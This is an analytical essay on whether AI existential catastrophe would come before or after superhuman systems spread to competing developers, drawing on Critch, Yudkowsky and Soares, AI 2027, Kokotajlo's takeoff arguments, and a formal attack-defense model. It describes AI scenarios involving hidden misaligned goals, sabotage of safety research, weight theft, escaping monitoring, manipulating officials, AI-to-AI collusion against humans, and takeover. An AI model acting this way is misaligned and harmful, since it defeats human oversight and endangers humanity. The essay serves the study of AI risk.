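# Whether catastrophic AI failure would come before or after superhuman systems spread to competing actors

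## The question and its terms

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes away humanity's ability to shape its own future. People who take the risk seriously disagree about whether catastrophic failure would come before or after superhuman systems spread to competing actors. Some expect it from the first AI system that clearly exceeds human ability, while only one developer has one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, are the best-known holders of this view. Others expect most of the danger later, when many competing companies and governments run such systems. The main proponent of this second view is Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has worked at UC Berkeley.

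The dispute matters because humanity could survive the first superhuman systems and still face a larger danger afterward. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) estimated a roughly 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first few AGI systems and goes extinct as a result. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, a slightly lower bar than "superhuman".) Critch gave a further 50% chance that humanity survives the arrival of AGI but goes extinct later, as people gradually cede the economy to machines. On those figures, humanity survives the first systems in 65 of 100 futures but later goes extinct in 50 of those 65.

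The figures are one person's judgement, and the claim doesn't depend on them, since somebody who puts the total risk at 5% can still think most of the risk comes later. Critch's dividing line also doesn't quite match the question here, because "the first few" systems might already belong to several rivals. Critch had the same underlying worry before giving these figures, and others share it. The Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) gives competition among multiple AIs and their stakeholders as Critch's most likely source of existential risk. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an online essay, optimistically assumes that developers can make AI systems follow their operators' intentions. It still argues that humanity could live with several human-controlled superintelligences only if there were just a handful,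 in the hands of a few governments.

### One system or many

A superhuman system is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all the intellectual work that gives people power, such as science, engineering, persuasion, and military or business strategy. These examples come from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which sets a lower bar by requiring only that a system outperform the best humans at some set of such tasks.

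Spread, or multipolar deployment, is the stage at which several competing companies or states run superhuman systems of roughly comparable strength. A million copies of one system on one company's computers do not count as spread. Renting the system to a million customers does not count either, as long as that company alone decides what the system is and whether it stays on.

The terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a unipolar outcome, one AI system, or one actor controlling it, ends up with no effective rival. It does so by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. In a multipolar outcome, several superintelligent powers go on competing after the transition. *Multipolar Scenarios*, by Raemon and Dakara, defines this more loosely as an outcome in which no single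 AI or agent takes over the world. Bostrom's earlier paper *What is a Singleton?* (2005) used the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

"Unipolar" and "multipolar" describe where things end up, not the order in which they happen. A developer might be the only one with a superhuman system for six months before others get their own, without any unipolar outcome. A world of many rival systems might also come under the rule of one, years after the spread. So "unipolar" does not mean "early", although writers often conflate the two.

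Lead time is how long the most advanced developer stays ahead of the next one. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, which may take days or decades. Carlsmith distinguishes a fast takeoff from a concentrated one, in which one actor or group ends up with far more powerful AI than anyone else. A takeoff can be fast without being concentrated if several developers advance together.

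A misaligned system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. An AI takeover occurs when AI systems with goals people would not endorse come to make the most important decisions. It does not require a single system to be in charge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes loss of control as something one or many systems could cause, by accident or on purpose, including through slow growth in AI's economic, cultural and governmental influence.

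### Two meanings of "first failure"

"The first catastrophic failure" could mean a survivable incident, in which AI does serious damage or slips out of control on a large scale for the first time, and people repair what they can and carry on. It could also mean the existential catastrophe itself. Carlsmith treats these as separate steps in the argument. At one step, misaligned systems seeking power together do more than a trillion dollars of damage. At the next, their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity. The trillion-dollar disaster could happen without leading to the next step.

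A catastrophe is existential if humanity cannot recover from it, and the size of the damage is only a rough guide to whether recovery is possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists three existential endpoints: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent human disempowerment. On its account, a catastrophe of any size falls short of existential if people survive, keep or can rebuild enough of civilization, and can still regain a meaningful say in their future. A peaceful and prosperous world can fail this test if its people have permanently lost any influence over its direction. Because the distinction depends on recovery, nobody may know on the day of an incident whether it is existential.

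The distinction also affects how the probabilities add up. An existential catastrophe can, for practical purposes, happen only once, so the probabilities that it happens before the spread, after the spread, or never add up to 100%. Survivable incidents can happen several times, both before and after the spread, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%.

So one person can say that the first failure will come before the spread, another that it will come after, and both can be right if the first means a survivable incident and the second means an existential failure. Weaker systems are easier to correct, as Carlsmith points out, and also more likely to misbehave where somebody will correct them, because they are worse at anticipating what people will notice. That is a reason to expect survivable incidents early, perhaps before any system is superhuman, but it is not evidence that the existential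 failure will come early.

A warning shot is a survivable incident that could prompt action, but writers apply the term to different kinds of incident. Carlsmith uses it for misaligned power-seeking that people see and correct in comparatively weak systems, which might happen inside a laboratory and hurt nobody. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to AGI, uses it for a limited disaster in the outside world, a "Chernobyl moment". Either kind of incident may or may not change what developers and governments do.

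### Four orderings

Combining the two meanings of failure with the spread, and asking whether particular systems are to blame, gives four cases worth keeping apart:

- An existential failure before the spread: the only superhuman system in the world escapes its developer's control and overpowers everyone before any rival finishes building another.
- A survivable incident before the spread: the leading developer's system copies itself onto outside computers and cripples a payments network, and engineers spend a month hunting down the copies.
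- A takeover by particular systems after the spread: five companies run superhuman systems, and two of the five, both misaligned, cooperate to seize power from people and from the other three.
- A catastrophe after the spread in which no single system fails: automated companies trade ever faster with one another, each maximizing production in its own industry, until together they have used up the farmland and water that people need.

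The last example condenses a story from Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), a set of scenarios in which humanity dies out without any single person, company or machine being the cause. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as the result of many agents' actions, with no single defining event.

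A survivable incident before the spread could precede any of the other three cases and might change their odds. The line between a takeover by particular systems and a catastrophe without a culprit is less sharp than it looks in the list. In another of Critch's stories, two countries each use AI to watch the other's weapons, one country's detector malfunctions, and the automatic retaliation kills everyone. Critch counts the countries' mutual threats, as well as the malfunction, as an essential part of the cause, because without them the malfunction would have been a false alarm.

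### Three ways to date a catastrophe

People who agree on the whole course of events can still disagree about whether the catastrophe came before or after the spread, because they date the catastrophe differently. One person might date it to its cause, such as the day somebody trains the fatal system or sets up the fatal arrangement. Another might date it to the point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent it, and a third to when the harm becomes visible.

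Suppose a developer finishes the first superhuman system in 2030, with a flaw in its goals that nobody notices. By 2032, three rivals have built comparable systems by copying the first one, including its flaw. By 2034, these systems run so much of the power supply and the armed forces that people can no longer remove them. People begin to die in 2040. The disaster comes two years before the spread if we date it by its cause, two years after if we date it by the point of no return, and eight years after if we date it by the first deaths. An observer in 2038 who was dating it by deaths might well say that it hadn't happened.

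Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues for dating an AI takeover by the point of no return, because that is when efforts to reduce the risk stop working. The post quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who likewise recommends focusing on when people can act rather than when the event occurs. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman system exists but is still confined. Nobody knows how to align it, other developers will soon have their own, and too little time remains to persuade them of the danger. They will deploy misaligned systems, and the conquest of the world may then take years. The harm comes through the spread of these systems, but the point of no return passes before the spread begins. In another example, weak and narrow AI systems make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down, and the point of no return passes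 before any superhuman system exists.

Critch uses a similar date, the moment when developments "seal our fate". Of the 35% Critch assigned to losing control of the first AGI systems, 28 points were for that moment coming between late 2024 and 2030, with everyone dead before 2040. Of the 50% assigned to the later, gradual process, 40 points were for it coming between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050. On both paths, a decade or more could pass between that moment and the last deaths.

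In the LessWrong comments on *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, one reader objected that any technology able to wipe out humanity through loss of control within ten years would make the slow industrial route redundant. Critch agreed for extinctions that *finish* within ten years, but said the 50% was mostly about extinctions that become inevitable in the 2030s and finish later. If humanity loses control of an early system and then dies out slowly as machines take over industry, Critch attributes the extinction to the early loss of control, because people could no longer prevent it after that. Classifying the same case by the manner of death would attribute it to the industrial takeover instead.

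The point of no return is the most useful of the three dates for deciding what to do and when, but nobody can observe it directly, and it may not be a single moment. Kokotajlo grants that influence over the future could decline over several years, and might have begun to already. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual path to disempowerment in which people hand over consequential decisions, lose influence, and eventually have no realistic way to regain it. On that path, the date of visible harm may never come, because life can stay comfortable throughout. We can say only approximately whether such a gradual process comes before or after the spread.

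Early risk is the probability that the point of no return comes before superhuman systems spread to competing actors, and late risk is the probability that it comes after. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a given year if none has happened yet. A steady hazard rate of 2% a year gives about an 18% chance of catastrophe over a decade, so the total risk in a stage depends on its length as well as its hazard rate.

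The balance between early and late risk affects what is worth working on. If nearly all the risk is early, the work that matters is on the first superhuman system and the few people building it. If much of it is late, making that system obedient will not by itself solve the later problem of competition and institutions. Critch thought the early danger was nearer in time, but he spent only a day or a day and a half of each working week on it. He had founded a healthcare company partly with the later danger in mind.

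Most single figures for the "probability of doom" also don't show how the risk divides between failure before and after superhuman systems spread. Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes on human extinction, cites Ord's estimate of about one in ten and Yudkowsky's of more than 95%. Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a hundred years, while Yudkowsky's is for annihilation. Torres doesn't divide either figure into early and late failure. Two people who both answered "10%" could expect the catastrophe at different stages, and would then have good reason to spend the same money on different things.

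## How the first superhuman system could cause catastrophe before rivals have one

In the usual account of an early catastrophe, a developer trains a superhuman system before anyone else has one, and the system's goals differ from the ones the developer intended. The system behaves well while it is too weak to win a conflict with people, so nobody corrects it. It then gains a decisive strategic advantage, and people lose the power to change the outcome before a second developer finishes a comparable system.

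Two detailed stories roughly follow this course. One, in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is about a fictional AI system named Sable. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus's (2025) review for the law and security site Lawfare, Sable gets past its safety guardrails and steals its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It then runs a copy that nobody monitors, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It improves itself into a full superintelligence only after that. The other story, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), is about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

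### What each step requires

An AI system could end up with the wrong goals because nobody writes its goals into it directly. Engineers set up billions of numbers, and an optimization procedure adjusts them until the system performs well. Nobody can read the finished numbers and tell what behavior they encode. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this process to evolution, which favored survival and reproduction but produced creatures that crave ice cream.

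*AI 2027* describes more specifically how the goals go wrong. OpenBrain trains a system called Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks, and only a small part of the training rewards honesty. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training can't distinguish honest claims from those that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up with drives to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it treats everything else as an annoying constraint.

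Training might instead work well enough that the system never develops the wrong goals. Even if it does develop them, wrong goals aren't always dangerous. Agent-4's predecessor, Agent-3, flatters its users and covers up its failures, but it doesn't plot against the company. An early catastrophe requires a system whose goals extend beyond its current task and would be better served by taking power from people.

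To hide those goals, the system must understand that people are watching and would retrain it, care enough about later outcomes to wait, and make few mistakes in the meantime. Developers can try to catch it in several ways, such as staging fake opportunities for misbehavior or examining its internal activity. In *AI 2027* they more or less succeed. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety research, which suggests the copies had been trying to sabotage it. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover. But each finding has an innocent explanation, and the company carries on. So even quite poor concealment can work if it leaves enough doubt for people who already want to continue.

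A decisive strategic advantage requires turning intelligence into power. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think far faster than people, copy itself in minutes and find technologies that nobody anticipated. They compare the resulting conflict to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. But a modern army already has its weapons, while a new system would have to design and build its own, or get someone else to. *AI 2027* describes a less exotic route, in which people hand over power voluntarily. An AI called Agent-5 gives excellent advice, does favors for officials and gains more autonomy each month. According to *AI 2027*, this would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

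For the catastrophe to come first, the system has to reach the point where people can no longer stop it before rivals catch up. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and its system needs four months to reach that point. The catastrophe then counts as coming before rivals have such systems, even if the conquest takes another ten years. If the system needs a year, rivals will have their own systems while people can still stop the first one. The system might gain time by sabotaging rivals' work. The developer could also lose its lead immediately if a spy copied the system's weights, because the copy would be a second superhuman system with the same flaws.

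### Why humanity might get only one try

These steps show how an early catastrophe could happen. Yudkowsky and Soares make the much stronger claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. Much of their confidence comes from the idea that humanity gets only one try at aligning a system that could defeat it.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) argues that if an artificial superintelligence (ASI) can defeat humanity and turns out to be misaligned, nobody will be left to fix the mistake. People can therefore learn from failed experiments only on systems too weak to defeat them. Those systems differ from the dangerous one in many ways, and in particular, a weak system that reasons correctly will see that it can't win. Yudkowsky compares this to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether they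 can be trusted with a billion, since even if the borrower is the same person, only the larger sum is worth stealing.

Space probes show how well-prepared engineers can fail under similar conditions. NASA launched the Mars Observer in 1992 after years of preparation, and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel vapors had leaked and built up during eleven months in zero gravity, which no test on Earth had reproduced. With the Viking 1 lander, engineers could correct errors after launch by sending new software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. An AI system that people plan to correct after deployment has the same weakness, because an error can disable the means of correction.

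The argument allows for learning from weaker systems, although critics have often read it as ruling this out. Yudkowsky says that knowledge of physics and earlier probes got the Mars Observer almost all the way to Mars, but the mission still failed. The disagreement is about how much of what developers learn from safe systems will carry over to a dangerous one. Yudkowsky thinks far too little will, given how poorly anyone understands what happens inside current AI. Failures like the Mars Observer's show that careful testing can miss a fatal flaw, but they don't establish how often AI safety methods would fail, and many space probes do reach their destinations.

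### Slow progress and the single try

Clara Collier, reviewing the book for *Asterisk* magazine, objected that its whole case depends on an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. If progress is continuous, Collier argued, humanity gets more than one try. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defense of the book, replies that an intelligence explosion is likely enough but that the argument doesn't need one. The book deliberately gives Sable little ability to improve itself, and humanity loses control well before Sable becomes vastly superintelligent.

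The defense uses the analogy of an asteroid on course for Earth, detected so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers would know a great deal from earlier spacecraft, but that wouldn't give them a second attempt. Similarly, slow progress gives developers more practice on systems that can't take over the world. If one of those systems tries and fails, developers learn something useful, but they still have no experience with a system that would have succeeded. According to the defense, going slowly helps, but practice on an easier problem doesn't count as a try at the hard one.

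This seems right but incomplete. Even if progress is slow, there will be a first time that AI systems could defeat humanity if they tried. But the asteroid comparison leaves out that slower progress makes those systems less different from the ones before them. A developer who has safely handled a system almost as capable has better evidence than one who has only handled chatbots.

The argument doesn't depend on there being a single system either. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman systems around the world, all waiting until a change of strategy would succeed. In the book's online supplement, they say it is hard to tell whether one dominant AI will emerge. Yudkowsky answers the proposal that several superintelligences could police one another by pointing out that humanity would get only one try at that arrangement too.

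The one-try argument applies equally well to one system or thousands, so it can't show that catastrophe would come before superhuman systems spread. That conclusion also requires the first system to be able to win before others arrive. *Contra Collier on IABIED* attributes roughly that belief to Yudkowsky as a default guess, on the assumption of an extremely rapid takeoff. Someone could accept the whole one-try argument, reject the guess about takeoff, and expect most of the danger to come after the systems have spread.

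### Objections and replies

Kraus argues that the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The book's case depends on pessimistic answers to all three.

On the difficulty of alignment, Kraus points out that evolution had no engineers to pause it, check its progress and add clever test cases. AI developers can do all of this, and they might also use AI systems to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system clever enough to find the solution would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are correct. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system capable enough to contribute useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone. This fairly modest claim is enough to count against near-certainty,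 though a useful idea is still far from a solution.

Many of Sable's successes depend on other people's carelessness. Its developers ignore that it has begun thinking in a language they can't interpret. Better security at the company might have kept its weights from being copied out, and better security at the biology laboratories might have prevented the pandemic. Cheap AI monitors could read a suspect system's memory and messages around the clock. Kraus also doubts that a moderately superhuman system could quickly invent something like microscopic self-replicating factories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to avoid slow experiments by running simulations, extracting more from existing data, and overengineering its designs to allow for uncertainty. These methods could save a lot of time, but nobody knows how much, and that may determine whether a misaligned system could win during a lead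 of a few months.

The book's story also assumes that society does little to prepare for powerful AI. When Sable finishes training, it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, yet nobody has done serious safety testing and there is no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus finds this implausible and expects visible disruption before that point to prompt a response. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity responds badly to shocks. Whether a survivable disaster would change what people do is a large, separate question.

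Kraus's sharpest criticism is that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why AI should jump from systems weak enough to study safely to systems strong enough to be fatal. Without such a jump, developers could use each generation to help align the next, and their methods might keep working.

Some safety researchers who take AI takeover seriously make a more specific version of this objection. They consider a case in which systems about as good as skilled people at software engineering, AI research and computer security exist for three years before any wildly superhuman system does. Developers could then use a large workforce of these weaker systems to do safety research and monitor the superhuman one. They would also have three years of evidence about how the weaker systems misbehave. One of these researchers personally estimated that a window of that length would make takeover about three times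 less likely.

Yudkowsky replies to this line of argument by imagining a city raising a dragon. The dragon may take ten years or a single day to grow up, but the first time it is strong enough to burn the city, the city's survival depends on whether what people learned while it was young still applies. Suppose two dozen things change between the safe period and the dangerous one. Developers might notice early signs of twelve and foresee another six by careful thought, which leaves six they haven't prepared for.

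The critics answer that a change in conditions doesn't by itself make failure likely, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Anyone predicting failure has to explain why a safety method would stop working once a system can take over, and the best candidate is deception. A system that is already plotting has reason to behave well until it can win, so developers learn little from its good behavior before then. But if earlier systems are not plotting, there is less reason to expect trouble at exactly the level of ability where takeover becomes possible. The likelihood of such a failure therefore depends largely on whether AI systems begin to scheme while they are still bad at it, when developers can catch and study them.

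A window also helps only if developers use it for safety work. Defenders of the one-try argument doubt they would, because near-human systems can speed up work on more powerful AI as well as on safety, and commercial incentives favor more powerful AI. Three years might also be long enough for rivals to catch up, which could offset part of the reduction in early risk by raising the risk of catastrophe after superhuman systems spread.

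### Why use inside a laboratory could be enough

This kind of failure may happen before a company releases its system. The most valuable early use of a superhuman system may be AI research, which a company can do in its own data centers without selling anything.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the company OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its AI system Agent-4 at about fifty times human thinking speed. The copies do most of the company's research, run its cybersecurity and design the next system. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because it already has what it needs inside the company, including computing power, management's trust and control over its successor's training. It uses that control to build Agent-5, whose main goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 eventually takes power, and it gets its goals inside the company before any customer has used it or Agent-4.

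Keeping a system in-house can remove some of the usual checks. OpenBrain holds back the earlier Agent-2 partly because it looks dangerous, so only a small group of staff and officials, including some Chinese spies, know its full abilities. The company has promised to share models with the British government's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as external release, so the institute learns nothing about the internal systems. Outside evaluators test a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, a week before it goes on sale. A rule that applies only at release would cover that model but not Agent-4, which stays in-house.

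The laboratory is also where people have the most control, because they own the machines, can read the logs and can switch the system off. *AI 2027* describes an open coup as risky for Agent-5 even in December 2027, after it has gained access to senior officials, because people could probably still shut it down. Agent-5 overcomes this obstacle by advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders until they depend on it. So internal use is enough to give the successor the wrong goals, but in this story the loss of control also requires influence outside the company, which the system gains through restricted access for powerful people months before the public can use it.

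### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The scenario's two endings split in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives decides what to do about Agent-4. In the "slowdown" ending, humans remain in control. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and everyone except perhaps a few survivors is dead by the end of 2030. The race ending involves a rival almost throughout, although it looks at first like a catastrophe caused by a single system.

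| Date | What happens in the race ending | Where the rival stands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is at work inside OpenBrain with the wrong goals | DeepCent is two months behind |
| October 2027 | The committee votes to continue | Still two months behind |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 completes Agent-5, and OpenBrain puts it to use internally | Three months behind |
| December 2027 | Probably the last month in which people could have kept control | No superhuman system yet |
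| Early 2028 | Agent-5 gains influence over government | DeepCent-2 is mildly superhuman, with different wrong goals |
| By mid-2028 | OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public | The two AI systems have agreed to support each other against humans |
| 2029 | A joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces both | No rival remains |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons | |

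If we date the catastrophe by its cause, it comes in September 2027, or perhaps with the October vote, when people still had a realistic chance to stop. The point of no return comes around the end of December. Both dates fall before the public release and before China has a superhuman system, so the case counts as early risk. The gap is small, though, because DeepCent-2 arrives early in 2028, perhaps only weeks after people lose control. The deaths come more than two years later, so dating the catastrophe by them would place it well after superhuman systems have spread.

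Competition can also help cause a catastrophe while only one developer has a superhuman system. OpenBrain's leaders are interested in the safety team's proposal to shelve Agent-4, but one of the main arguments against it is that DeepCent is only two months behind. If DeepCent had been two years behind, the leaders might well have voted to shelve Agent-4.

Agent-5 also never gains a decisive strategic advantage in the strict sense, because it never overpowers DeepCent-2. The two compromise to avoid a fight. Humanity has lost control by the end of 2027, but the world becomes unipolar only in 2029, when their joint successor takes over. DeepCent-2 exists for more than a year without helping people, because it is misaligned too. With better goals, it might have exposed Agent-5, since it is the only one in the story that understands what Agent-5 is doing.

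The authors have since revised parts of the forecast behind the story. In July 2025 they said an updated model had moved their median date for a superhuman coder (an AI that can do all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply) a year and a half later, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In November 2025 they clarified that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI at publication, and that their medians had been somewhat later. In December they corrected a graph of AI progress because they had generated the original curve incorrectly. They also noted that Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, after allowing for factors outside the model, had been 2030.

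A change in the scenario's pace could change the order of events, although moving the whole story a few years later would not. AI 2027 says the progress it describes during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. At the slowest pace, the four months from September to December would become twenty. If DeepCent remained about three calendar months behind, its superhuman system would arrive while people could still change the outcome.

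## What decides whether superhuman systems spread first

Superhuman systems will generally spread to competing actors before people lose the ability to stop the first one if the leader's lead time is shorter than the takeover time, which is how long the first system needs to become unstoppable. Both are measured from the day that system first exists. If it never seeks power, it has no takeover time, and the spread comes first unless its developer or a government prevents it.

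Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its rivals. In a slow takeoff, its system might need three more years of improvement before it could overcome human resistance, and rivals would have superhuman systems for the last two and a half of those years. In a fast takeoff, it might need only six weeks, so it would be able to overcome human resistance four and a half months before any rival had a superhuman system.

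This simple count can mislead, because a rival that reaches the level the leader had six months ago may still be much weaker than the leader is now. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss an example of Bostrom's in their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*. A takeoff lasts one year. It takes nine months to reach a "crossover", after which the system does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project that starts six months early becomes strongly superintelligent three months before its follower reaches the crossover, which Bostrom thinks would give it a decisive strategic advantage. Stretching or squeezing that year, while keeping its proportions, changes the result:

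| Length of takeoff | Leader reaches strong superintelligence | Follower reaches the crossover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | Month 2 | Month 7½ |
| 12 months (Bostrom's example) | Month 12 | Month 15 |
| 48 months | Month 48 | Month 42 |

With these proportions, the leader finishes its takeoff before the follower reaches crossover if the takeoff lasts less than two years. The calculation assumes that the follower is always exactly six months behind, which is the most disputed point.

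### Whether a gradual takeoff favors the spread

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could pull away from its competitors even in a gradual takeoff. He was disputing the view that the spread would come first because many companies and countries would advance together, copying and trading ideas, so a project could pull away only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. For the sake of argument, he accepted a forecast by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

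Kokotajlo argued from military history that, on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. Germany in 1939 would very likely have defeated the whole world of 1910, and the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If a thirty-year lead was decisive then, a three-year lead should be decisive when progress is 10 times faster, and a lead of about four months when it is 100 times faster.

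A project could build such a lead even if the rest of the world together discovered far more. Published ideas are available to every project, so the project with the most unpublished ideas of its own is ahead of each of the others. Leaks could destroy this advantage, but Kokotajlo didn't expect them to become 10 to 100 times more frequent just because research became that much faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage in a gradual takeoff at 30% or more.

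Kokotajlo's illustration has an arithmetic slip. The leader's one-year lead shrinks to six months midway through the takeoff, and he equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times the industrial-era pace, six months is worth only 5 to 50 years. Six months would reach the thirty-year benchmark only if progress were at least sixty times faster.

A more basic problem is that rivals speed up too. Kokotajlo found this flaw himself, and wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his original argument "was wrong". He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 100 private ideas and its rival discovers ten a month, so the rival is ten months behind. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rival needs only one month to find the same 100 ideas. The speedup therefore shortens the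 leader's lead by the same factor as it shortens the lead needed for a decisive advantage.

The review compares the projects to two cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. If each relies on its own engine, the distance between them grows but the gap stays at three seconds. If a strong wind, representing progress that everybody shares, supplies most of the acceleration for both, the gap in seconds shrinks. So a gradual takeoff favors an early winner if the leader makes most of its progress privately, because its lead in months stays about the same while the lead it needs gets shorter. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its lead shrinks almost as fast as the lead it needs.

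Kokotajlo still thought that a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. He also pointed out that such a corporation wouldn't have to fight its own government, because it might come to control the government through lobbying and activism, perhaps after its own AI systems had taken control of the company. Spying depends on people and institutions that may not speed up as much as AI research does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough.

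### When one system survives and when many do

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn the race between two AI systems into a formal model. They assume that both systems want power, that the leader will attack any potential rival as soon as it can, and that the follower will prepare a defense. The model has four durations:

- Takeoff time is how long a system takes to become free to pursue its goals and able to attack or defend. It is the same for both systems.
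- Lag time is how far the follower's takeoff starts behind the leader's.
- Attack time is how long the leader needs, after its takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables an undefended rival.
- Defense time is how long the follower needs, after its own takeoff, to protect itself.

The leader can strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The follower is safe after the lag, its takeoff time and its defense time. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves a short condition. Only one system survives if

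attack time < lag time + defense time.

The top and bottom rows of the table below use average values that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein chose as illustrations, which we interpret as days. We added the middle row.

| Lag | Attack | Defense | What happens, counting from the end of the leader's takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 6 | 3 | The leader strikes on day 6, long before the rival is ready on day 60. One system survives. |
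| 20 | 25 | 10 | The rival is ready on day 20 but undefended until day 30. The leader strikes on day 25, and one system survives. |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | The rival has a defense by day 18, and the leader can't strike until day 30. Both survive. |

When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for modest uncertainty about each duration, a single survivor is almost certain in the top row and has about a 0.3% chance in the bottom row. In the middle row, one system wins even though two had existed for five days, so the model's probability of a single survivor includes wins both before and after the spread begins.

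The model favors the attacker, because the leader wins if either the lag is long or defense takes longer than attack. In computer security, attack may well be quicker when both sides invest little. If the attacker and the defender each have time to find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will work. With more investment, the defender can find and fix nearly all the flaws, and the advantage may shift to defense.

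Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let the systems choose whether to attack. A leader that loses little by failing will attack even if success is unlikely. The prospect of retaliation or of losing valuable trade gives it a reason to hold back. Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attack, because a system that might be second without knowing it has more reason to protect itself. More rivals also make a single survivor less likely, because the attacker has to divide its resources and still defeat all of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think people would be safer with many survivors, but the model's results don't depend on that judgement.

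The model appears to contradict Bostrom on takeoff, since takeoff time doesn't affect its result. This is because the model assumes that a finished defense always works, however much stronger the attacker has become. If relative strength matters, a leader that pulls far ahead during takeoff could break through, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff would then matter again. They also assume that the systems can't make binding agreements. If two systems could, they might divide the world between them and leave people out, as the rival systems in *AI 2027* do.

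The model's attack time also differs from takeover time. It measures how quickly one AI system can disable another, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think disempowering humanity would be more like a conventional war. A system might wreck a rival laboratory's computers in a week and still depend for years on power stations that people run. There would then be only one superhuman system, but people could still switch it off.

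### How one controllable system becomes many

The spread can also happen without any hostile system. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, start from a case in which one person or unified organization can successfully delegate work to one powerful AI system. They describe four pressures that would make this arrangement hard to sustain:

- Outsiders see how much the system can do and want to own it or share control of it.
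- Its creators disagree about how to use it. They may never have settled the question, especially if they weren't sure the project would succeed.
- The creators can make money by copying the system and selling the copies.
- Other research groups see what is possible and try to reproduce it.

Sales and imitation create more superhuman systems. A dispute over ownership or use can put more people in charge, but it doesn't count as spread while everyone still shares one system. If the losing faction leaves with the weights and enough money to run them, or if a government insists on having its own copy, two independent actors will have equally strong systems. Copying the weights takes far less time than building a system from scratch, so the first actor's lead could end in a week.

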